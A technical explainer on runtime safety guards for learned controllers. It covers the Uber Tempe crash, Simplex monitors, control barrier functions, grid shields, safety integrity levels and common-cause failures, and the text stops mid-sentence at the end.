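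At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. It did not warn the operator when this second began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

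When that second ended, the software still could not prevent the collision without exceeding its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software made a larger error before the one-second delay, when it lost more valuable time by repeatedly discarding the woman's movement history. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within the system's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to around 50 km/h, because the limits let braking build up so slowly. Misclassification started the sequence, but the car failed to brake because of the rules Uber's engineers had chosen for handling uncertain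 perception.

#### The protection Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 69 km/h. These functions worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the car's brake unit could not prioritize between competing braking commands.

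Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own system active. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. In closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it, which gives Volvo's result some support.

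Uber relied on the operator to replace this protection. Records show that her phone was streaming a television programme during the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start preventing the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test vehicles from two people to one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

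Before Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking systems. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

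Within nine months, the companies found engineering solutions to both obstacles to keeping Volvo's system active. The NTSB concluded that switching the system off without replacing its full capabilities had removed a layer of protection. Before the first road test, anyone who retrofits a car with a learned driver can list every protective function of the original car and check which ones still work while the new system is driving.

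### How railways keep protection separate

Railways can add a new driving system and keep the old protection in place. On many metro lines, automatic train operation accelerates the train and stops it at platforms. The signalling equipment sends the point that the train must not pass to a separate system, automatic train protection. This system calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before that point, and applies the emergency brake if the train goes faster. For example, a train that can reliably brake at 0.8 m/s² needs 250 metres to stop from 72 km/h.

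The train protection system stays active whether a person or a computer is driving, and its braking command takes priority. A railway could therefore test a machine-learning driver that saves energy without giving it control over the limits. Uber's test car had no such clear priority between its two braking systems.

A car has a harder task than a train because no signalling system reserves the road ahead for it. The car's protective layer has to find pedestrians and other vehicles with its own sensors. Train protection does not normally detect people on the track, which is one reason many driverless metros use fences or platform doors. On open track, a driverless train would need to recognise obstacles and face much the same perception problem as a car.

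### What is on public roads in late 2026

Many production cars already combine learned perception with conventional decision rules to support emergency braking and lane keeping. Drivers also use openpilot on public roads, but they must supervise it.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production model, uses the parallel arrangement, according to NVIDIA. Mercedes-Benz states that it developed its first assistance system for point-to-point city driving in Western markets with NVIDIA, and that it works with Momenta in China. The trade publication Just Auto reported that NVIDIA's software would enter the CLA as a "Level 2++" system. This industry label is not part of SAE's scale, and the driver remains responsible. These announcements do not show how many drivers use the system or in which countries it is active.

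The same arrangement is still only planned for driverless vehicles. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes a future robotaxi that runs end-to-end and classical stacks in parallel. NVIDIA intends to offer it through Uber's ride-hailing platform. The car is meant to operate at Level 4, which requires it to handle its own failures within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it was designed for. With no driver to take over, the vehicle would need a safe path to follow whenever it rejected a dangerous one.

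## How a runtime guard limits a learned component

The interface board in openpilot applies the same limits to every command, so it allows an acceleration of 2 m/s² whether the road is empty or a lorry is standing 40 metres ahead. A more capable runtime guard also uses the current state of the car or grid. It has to intervene while a safe command is still available, because rejecting a dangerous command does not help if every alternative is also dangerous.

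### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026). It remains a standard design. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives it the same role in machines that use large general-purpose neural networks.

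The architecture has three parts. A learned controller normally runs the equipment, a simpler and verified fallback controller stands by, and a monitor chooses between them. Engineers do not have to prove anything about the learned controller. They have to show that the fallback controller can keep the system safe from a known set of states, called the safe envelope, and that the monitor will switch before the system leaves it. In each control cycle:

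1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the system would reach by the next cycle if it carried out the command.
3. If that state is inside the safe envelope, the monitor passes the command to the equipment.
4. If it is outside, the monitor discards the command and the fallback controller takes over.
5. The fallback controller stays in charge until the system is well inside the envelope again.

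Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 36 metres from a stationary lorry, and its fallback controller can brake at 6 m/s². If the brakes act at once, the car needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop, so it is inside the envelope. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. If the learned controller proposes to hold the speed, the monitor accepts the command because the car will be 34 metres from the lorry at the next check and will still need 33.3 metres to stop.

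If the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², then at the next check, a tenth of a second later, the car will be just under 34 metres from the obstacle but will need 34.3 metres to stop from its new speed of 20.3 m/s. The monitor therefore rejects the command. A monitor that checked only the current state would have accepted it, and by the next check the fallback controller could no longer have prevented a collision.

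The rule for returning control to the learned controller has to be stricter than the rule for taking it away. If the learned controller regained control as soon as the car was a centimetre inside the envelope, it might push the car out again, and the two controllers could alternate many times a second. A thermostat avoids the same problem by turning the heating on and off at different temperatures.

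### Calculating the safe envelope

For a car braking in a straight line, one formula gives the edge of the envelope. Most systems need a more general method because they have several variables that affect one another.

One way to define a safe envelope uses a Lyapunov function, V, which is zero at the desired state and larger elsewhere, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. Suppose engineers can show that the fallback controller always makes V fall when V is below some value c. If that controller takes over while V is below c, V will stay below c. The states with V below c therefore form a safe envelope, provided that none of them breaks a safety limit.

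Nesti and colleagues applied this method to a pole that a motor-driven arm keeps upright. The state x consists of two angles and two speeds of rotation. The function is V = xᵀPx, where P is a 4×4 matrix of weights, so the envelope is a four-dimensional ellipsoid. The weights were optimised to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The monitor switches to the fallback controller when V reaches 1 and back only when V falls below 0.1.

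They left out the prediction step because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true envelope. They warn that other designs should include it, since one bad command could make the system unrecoverable before the next check.

An ellipsoid is easy to check but may fit the true envelope poorly. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculated a closer fit for a wheeled robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Their software first finds a small ellipsoid in which the fallback controller is certain to settle. It then divides the other possible positions and headings into cells and calculates every route the robot could take from each cell over the next 3.5 seconds.

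If all the routes stay within one metre of the path and end in the ellipsoid, the software adds the cell to the envelope. Otherwise, it splits the cell and tries again. The calculation overestimates how far the routes spread, so it leaves out some safe cells. It took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback controller.

Jäger and colleagues repeat the calculation for paths that bend by different amounts. While the robot is moving, the monitor uses only the results for the bends just ahead. This gives the robot more room on gentle stretches than a single envelope covering every possible bend would.

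### Correcting a command with a control barrier function

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or discards it. With a control barrier function, a guard can instead change the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Engineers define a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x. It is positive inside the safe envelope and zero at the edge. The guard permits a command u only if

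dh/dt(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the margin's rate of change under the command, which is negative when the margin is shrinking. The second term limits how fast the guard lets the margin shrink. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it, so the system can approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow its approach as it gets closer. The guard picks the permitted command nearest to the learned controller's proposal (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Backup-Based Safety Filters*).

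In the lorry example, the margin h is the gap minus the stopping distance, or gap − v²/12. Suppose α(h) equals h per second, so that a margin of 10 metres may shrink at no more than 10 metres per second. The highest acceleration that the guard permits is then 6 × (h/v − 1). At 20 m/s this gives:

| Gap to the lorry (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 73.3 | 40 | 6 |
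| 53.3 | 20 | 0 |
| 43.3 | 10 | −3 |
| 38.3 | 5 | −4.5 |
| 33.3 | 0 | −6 |

If the learned controller commands a constant speed at a gap of 43.3 metres, the guard changes the command to braking at 3 m/s², but if the controller is braking at 4 m/s², the guard does not change the command. The Simplex monitor would not have intervened until the gap was about 35 metres, and would then have braked at the full 6 m/s².

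Engineers adjust this behaviour through α. Doubling α would let the car hold its speed until the margin was 10 metres instead of 20. However, values do not carry over between designs. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which tests a barrier-based planner on one-tenth-scale robot cars, a higher coefficient makes the driving more defensive.

Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The gap to the lorry would not work alone, because at 20 m/s and 5 metres away it is still positive, but no brakes could stop the car in time. One solution that Kim and colleagues review is to simulate the fallback controller from the current state and use the smallest margin along its path as h.

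### Shields for reinforcement learning

A shield checks each action that a reinforcement-learning agent chooses and replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. This suits grid switching because a breaker is either open or closed, so a guard cannot adjust a switching command slightly, as it can a braking command.

Model predictive shielding, which Kim and colleagues also review, tests an action by simulation. The guard simulates one control interval under the learned controller, followed by the fallback controller's whole manoeuvre. It allows the action if the system stays safe throughout and ends in a state that the fallback controller can maintain. The Simplex monitor in the lorry example made the same test with a formula instead of a simulation.

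Both tests depend on what the fallback controller could do, even if the learned controller's own plan is safe. Suppose a car is 30 metres from the lorry and its learned planner is about to steer it into an empty neighbouring lane. If the fallback controller can only brake in a straight line, it cannot stop the car in time, so the guard will block a safe lane change. Kim and colleagues identify this as a common source of unnecessary interventions.

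A method called gatekeeper reduces the problem by trying different switching times. For example, if the fallback controller could safely take over three seconds later, once the car is in the other lane, gatekeeper can let the manoeuvre go ahead. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learned controller act in every state where model predictive shielding would, and possibly in more. But the guard has to correctly predict the learned planner's behaviour and the surrounding traffic for all three seconds.

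### Conservatism, computing time and rapid switching

| | Simplex with a precalculated envelope | Control barrier function | Shield that simulates actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | High if the calculation covers only a small part of the true envelope | Depends on h and α; steps in early but gently | Depends on the fallback manoeuvre and how far ahead the simulation runs |
| Computing time in operation | Short, because most of the work is done beforehand | An optimisation in every cycle | One or more simulations for each proposed action |
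| Rapid switching | Likely unless the return threshold is stricter | Possible near the edge, where the correction can turn on and off | Possible if the agent keeps proposing blocked actions |

Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for small onboard computers. The optimisation behind a barrier function is quick when the command enters the equations of motion linearly, but for other systems it is hard to guarantee an answer before the next cycle. There may also be no command that meets every constraint, for example when a car has to brake hard for an obstacle but gently for the vehicle behind it.

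In their tests, the Simplex monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond cycle. A guard's running time depends on its programming as well as its method. The Simplex guard that Tsai and Hariri adapted for their driving simulator took 12.2 milliseconds per step, while their own guard, which predicts several steps ahead, took 0.08 milliseconds.

A guard can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback controller more weight near the edge of the envelope. This avoids abrupt changes, but Jäger and colleagues point out that conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

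### A following distance as the edge of the envelope

On a road with traffic, the guard also has to allow for what other drivers might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, includes a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane:

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking considered possible, while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

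With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. A guard could leave a learned planner unrestricted while the gap is above this distance and make the car brake at 4 m/s² or more once the gap falls below it.

Another driver can put the car outside this envelope by cutting in 20 metres ahead. The guarantee then lapses until the fallback controller has restored the gap, though the car will not necessarily crash. The calculation also depends on measured distance and speed, so a sensor fault that causes errors in the planner can cause errors in the guard too.

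### The N-1 rule as a guard

On a transmission grid, the N-1 rule can serve as the guard's test. Suppose three identical lines share 900 megawatts and each can carry 400. Each carries 300, or 75% of its limit. If one fails, the other two must carry 450 each, so the guard rejects any plan that leads to this state. It would accept a total flow of up to 800 megawatts, because losing a line would then put at most 400 on each of the others.

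A check of the intact grid alone would have approved the 900 megawatts. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) has the same weakness. It simulates a proposed action for one step and blocks it if any line would exceed its limit, but it does not test what would happen if a line then failed.

An N-1 guard needs many more calculations. The larger grid in the ToOp study has 752 failures to simulate, so each proposed action would need 753 power-flow calculations, including one for the intact grid. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per calculation, checking one action would take about 7.5 seconds, and checking a hundred would take over 12 minutes. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reduces the computation needed for this kind of screening by using a neural network to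 predict which actions are likely to cause overloads. A network can safely shorten the list of candidate actions if conventional software still checks the one chosen.

The fallback is harder to design for a grid than for a car. Suppose the three lines are carrying a total of 780 megawatts when one fails. The remaining two carry 390 each and are within their limits, but a second failure would put all 780 on one line. The grid would meet the N-1 rule again only once the total flow had dropped to 400 megawatts, and blocking further switching actions would not achieve that. The fallback controller therefore needs a prepared remedial action, such as redispatch.

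Malik's results suggest the same problem. He cut a line in a simulated 14-substation grid and ran each type of agent 20 times, for up to 200 steps. An unshielded agent lasted 50 steps on average, with an average peak loading of 121% of the limit. Adding a shield, which blocked about 24 actions per run, extended this to 158 steps, but the peak was still 114%. Blocking an action cannot relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. An agent with a two-level design and a shield lasted all 200 steps with a peak of 85%, and the shield hardly ever blocked an action.

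These results are weak evidence for the shield itself. Malik gives two different accounts of what replaces a blocked action. On a larger grid, an agent with no shield also lasted all 200 steps, with almost the same loading as the full design.

### Guards tested on robots and in simulators

Jäger and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They imitated a faulty learned controller by reversing a conventional controller's steering commands, so that the robot turned away from its path. In 4,000 idealised simulations, a monitor that predicted one cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead always kept the robot within one metre of the path. They then repeated the test with a real robot on circular tracks. The table combines the results for three fallback arrangements and three track curvatures.

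| Prediction time (s) | Interventions by the fallback controller | Times the robot exceeded one metre | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The equations behind the envelope left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the proof did not hold for the real robot. A longer prediction time made up for this, but the team had to find the right value by experiment. All three failures at 0.5 seconds occurred with an arrangement that switched between two fallback controllers. That arrangement had seemed best in the idealised simulations because it let the main controller drift further on average before stepping in.

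The team then used a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an outdoor track with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. The team excluded activations of the fallback controller at the start and end of the runs. Otherwise, the controller took over about once per run, for about a second. These runs show that the guard rarely interfered with a competent network, but they did not test the guard against a badly wrong one.

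Nesti and colleagues tested their pendulum by pushing it while a neural network was balancing the pole. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pole, and then switched back to the network. The network ran on a separate part of the computer with no direct access to the motor, and the monitor also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time. Checking the envelope took less than 0.4 microseconds of each 4-millisecond cycle, but the exchange with the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, which only just met the deadline.

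They also built a rover that drove itself down a corridor, using a laser scanner to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. As the rover approached an obstacle, the guard capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, and the guard slowed the rover enough for it to finish the course. These were demonstrations of single events, so they don't provide a failure rate.

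Control barrier functions have also been used on full-size machines. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a barrier-based guard on the VISTA F-16, an experimental fighter jet, and suggests that the same framework would work on ground vehicles.

A guard may detect a fault in time and still fail because its fallback controller is too limited. Tsai and Hariri ran each type of guard 108 times against faulty route commands. With no guard, the car completed 44% of its missions. With a Simplex guard that checked only driving safety, it still completed 44%. A Simplex guard that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the rate to 73%. In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback controller took over but could not rescue the mission, often because of dense traffic.

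In runs without faults, the better guard also blocked between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how many steps ahead it predicted.

### What a tight envelope costs

A small envelope is easier to prove safe because engineers can use pessimistic assumptions and simple shapes, but it leaves the learned component less room to be useful. In the following-distance example, the rear car's guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² accounts for most of the 43 metres. If engineers assumed 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to about 14 metres, and a lane of 5-metre cars could in theory carry about 3,700 cars an hour instead of 1,500. The shorter gap is safe only where the car can brake that hard, which rules out many wet roads.

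An N-1 guard limits the three lines in the earlier example to 800 megawatts, although together they could carry 1,200. Under the European Union's guideline, operators could run them at 900 if redispatch would bring the flow down to 800 in time after a failure. A guard that ignored such actions would be stricter than the rule operators already follow, and would reject some of the plans that justify using a learned component.

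Engineers may also loosen a guard because it intervenes too often. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's safety zones smaller at the sides because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this acceptable since the network could not request more than 1 m/s. The guard's protection therefore depended partly on a limit inside the component it was meant to guard against. Their simulated attack removed that limit, so the reason for accepting the smaller zones no longer held, although the rover still finished the course.

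Better calculations in the guard can sometimes recover performance without a measurable loss of safety. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compared guards in simulated races between small-scale cars, with 1,000 races for each guard. A guard designed only to avoid collisions kept 98.2% of races safe, but the car often got stuck behind a slower opponent and averaged one overtake per race. A guard also designed to help the car get ahead and stay there kept 98.0% of races safe and allowed an average of 9.6 overtakes. A third, designed to help the car get ahead but not stay there, kept only 56.8% safe. These guards used trained estimates of safety instead of a proven envelope, and even the two better ones failed in about one race in fifty.

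## How much risk a guard removes, and when both layers fail together

A guard that stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous commands may be ample for one learned component and far too weak for another. The risk that remains also depends on how often such commands arrive. Each one is a demand on the guard, and the basic relation is

hazard rate = demand rate × probability that the guard fails on demand

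Suppose a learned component issues one dangerous command per 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in 1,000 of them. A dangerous command then reaches the equipment about once every million hours. A fleet of vehicles driving a combined million hours a year would have about one such event a year, though not every one would cause a crash.

Halving either the component's dangerous errors or the guard's misses lowers the hazard rate by the same amount. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the formula holds only if the guard is adequately independent of the control system whose failures it has to catch.

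### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. It uses different measures depending on how often the function has to act. A low-demand function acts no more than once a year, like the household smoke alarm that Intertek (2026) gives as an example. A high-demand function acts more often, and a continuous one keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set out the bands:

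| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |

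The two columns roughly agree at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a guard that faces one demand a year and misses one in 1,000 allows about 10<sup>−7</sup> hazards per hour, which is SIL 2 in either column. With nine demands a year, the same guard allows 10<sup>−6</sup> hazards per hour, which is only SIL 1.

A company can cause this shift without changing the guard. Suppose engineers expected a conventional controller to fail once in ten years, and designed a guard for it that would miss one failure in 100. That gives one hazardous event in 1,000 years. If a learned component that issues nine dangerous commands a year replaces the controller, the interval drops to about 11 years. To restore the original interval, the guard could miss only about one dangerous command in 9,000.

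Lundteigen and colleagues describe a similar case from the process industry, a valve that has to open when pressure builds up in a flare system. At two demands a year, the valve function needs a failure probability of 0.005, which is SIL 2. At 20 demands a year, it needs 0.0005, which is SIL 3. Because a valve or sensor can break without anyone noticing until the next test or demand, the stricter target also means testing about 36 times a year instead of four. They consider this unrealistic, partly because so much testing would wear out the equipment.

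When demands are frequent, a dangerous command will follow a guard's failure almost immediately, so the hazard rate approaches the rate at which the guard fails. The standard therefore uses failures per hour in this mode. Multiplying by the demand rate would overstate the risk. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) reports the same overstatement for the region between rare and frequent demands.

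These formulas suit hardware that breaks at random. A software guard instead fails when its rules handle a situation wrongly or when it receives a false measurement, and the learned component may well fail in the same situation.

### When one fault defeats both layers

Suppose 5% of the dangerous commands in the first example come from a sensor fault that also prevents the guard from detecting them. These commands cause 50 hazardous events per million hours. The guard still misses one in 1,000 of the rest, which adds 0.95. The total is about 51 per million hours, or about 51 times the original figure.

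Improving the guard would barely help. If it missed one independent error in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the total would fall from 51 to 50. Halving the proportion of shared faults would nearly halve the total.

A fault that defeats two layers at once is a common-cause failure. In a vehicle, it can happen when both layers rely on the same perception software. In the earlier following-distance example, both cars drove at 20 m/s and the smallest safe gap was about 43 metres. Suppose the software reports 20 m/s for the car ahead when it is actually driving at 10 m/s. A slower car stops in a shorter distance, so the smallest safe gap is now about 62 metres. The learned planner keeps a gap of 45 metres, and the guard approves it because it calculates a minimum of 43 metres from the same wrong speed.

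If the car ahead then brakes as hard as possible and the rear car responds as the formula assumes, the rear car will hit it at about 42 km/h. Checking the formula or the code would not reveal this fault, because both are correct. A separate radar that measures closing speed directly could expose it, provided that the guard takes its speeds from that radar and not from the planner's list of objects.

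Littlewood and Rushby (2012) warn in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even in systems whose later stages are diverse. They cite a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in which a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data was to blame. On a grid, an out-of-date network model can also be a single point of failure if a learned planner and its N-1 check both use it.

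Even layers that share no parts can fail together, because some situations are hard for any design. Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and all the misses occur in fog, where 1% of obstacles appear. Each detector then misses 10% of the obstacles in fog. If their misses in fog are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle 1% of the time in fog, or one obstacle in 10,000 overall. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give one in a million.

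The probability in the basic relation must therefore describe how the guard performs when the learned component is wrong, which may be much worse than its average performance. This probability can also change when engineers retrain the component. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a learned driver with a separate safety monitor and found that further training could make the driver safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe.

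For example, suppose a driver makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor misses five of them. Training then removes 50 errors that the monitor used to catch and introduces five new ones that it misses. A developer who tracked only the driver's errors would see a large improvement, from 100 to 55, even though the number that get past the monitor had doubled from five to ten.

### A guard with its own obstacle detector

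One response is to give the guard a simpler way of finding obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the automated system had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. The fourth was the Uber crash in Tempe.

They argue that a guard against such crashes needs only to detect obstacles, not identify them. Their design extends the Simplex architecture to perception. The ordinary driving software, which uses neural networks, plans the journey. Alongside it, a geometric algorithm in the safety layer separates lidar points on the ground from those above the ground and groups the higher points into obstacles. If the driving software has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the safety layer stops the car.

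Engineers can analyse this algorithm in a way that they cannot yet analyse a large neural network. Under stated conditions, it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. As an illustration, take k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres. The algorithm will then detect any obstacle at least half a metre high from 40 metres away. A car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 69 km/h. To guarantee the same for obstacles 30 centimetres high, which it is certain to see only from 20 metres, it would have to drive at no more than about 46 km/h. The formula thus turns a property of the sensor into a speed limit.

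The drawback is a lot of needless braking, because the safety layer has no lane information and may stop for a car parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane markings. The layer then brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those further away. The paper permits this only for learned outputs that neither feed into obstacle detection nor depend on it, because otherwise an error could pass into both layers.

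They tested the designs in a driving simulator with a parked obstacle. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle in place. They ran each design ten times in each position.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | Collided in every run | Finished all 10 routes |
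| Perception Simplex | Never collided; stopped every time | Finished 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | Never collided; stopped every time | Finished 7 of 10 |

The safer designs were also slower. In the runs they finished, they took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone.

Synergistic Simplex also lets the safety layer send the obstacle's position back to the planner, so that the planner can look for another path before the brakes come on. The learned driver in these tests could not accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested the link separately, with a different planner in another simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 routes, succeeding when the planner began its lane change early enough.

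The results show that the safety layer catches the kind of error it was built for. They do not cover the 5% of sensor faults in the earlier example, since the paper assumes that every sensor works. The obstacles were also stationary, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. The weather was clear and there was no other traffic.

Using the lane markings brings back some of the dependence that the original design removed. Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output, but one neural network produces both from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a dirty lens could corrupt both at once. The paper's equations show that if both outputs are wrong, the new design can be more likely to fail than Perception Simplex, although it is never worse than the learned driver alone. Bansal and colleagues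 accept this because neither design guarantees safety in that case.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby asked what an assessor can claim for two layers when nobody can show that they fail independently. They started with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system ran on about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that engineers might plausibly claim it had no design faults.

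They call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
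2. B either contains a fault or it does not, and this is the same for every demand. Learning that B has a fault says nothing about whether A will fail on the next demand.
3. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the system fails on a demand with a probability of at most p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

The result is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. It avoids the fog problem by using a single fact about B's design instead of B's failure rate, which varies with the situation.

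Assessors do not know either probability exactly, and a doubt about a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement affects both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts in a separate term, C, and assume the worst, which is that a common fault always defeats the system. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>

where P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the assessors' estimates when there is no common fault. With C = 10<sup>−5</sup>, P<sub>A</sub> = 10<sup>−3</sup> and P<sub>B</sub> = 10<sup>−2</sup>, the system fails on about two demands in 100,000. If both channels improved to 10<sup>−4</sup>, their product would be only 10<sup>−8</sup>, but the total would stay at about 10<sup>−5</sup> because of C. Assessors in the UK commonly refuse to accept claims below 10<sup>−4</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup> for any system, however good the evidence for its parts.

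For a monitor that watches a continuously running controller, the corresponding bound is the rate of shared failures plus the product of the controller's failure rate and P<sub>B</sub>. This matches the vehicle example, which has 50 shared failures per million hours and about one from all other causes.

A learned component can serve as channel A, since the theory assumes that A has faults. The guard has to be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable. The interface board in openpilot or a train protection system might be that simple, but a guard that relies on a neural network to find pedestrians could not support the claim. The estimate of A's failure rate must also come from conditions like those of real operation, so it needs revision after retraining.

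Perfect software can still check the wrong thing. In the robot tests by Jäger and colleagues, for example, the equations for the safe envelope left out wheel slip. Littlewood and Rushby exclude this type of error from the claim of perfection because the match between a rule and the real danger varies from one situation to another.

### False interventions

A guard can also cause accidents by acting when nothing is wrong. If a car brakes hard on a motorway when the lane ahead is clear, the driver behind may run into it. Unlike a missed danger, a false alarm can cause harm even when the learned component is working correctly, and the risk grows with the number of checks.

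Suppose a guard checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it brakes needlessly about once in 28 hours. The learned component in the first example issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, so there are 36 false interventions for every necessary one. If one needless stop in 1,000 caused a rear-end collision, there would be 36 collisions per million hours. Without common-cause failures, only one dangerous command would get past the guard in the same million hours.

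Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the two risks:

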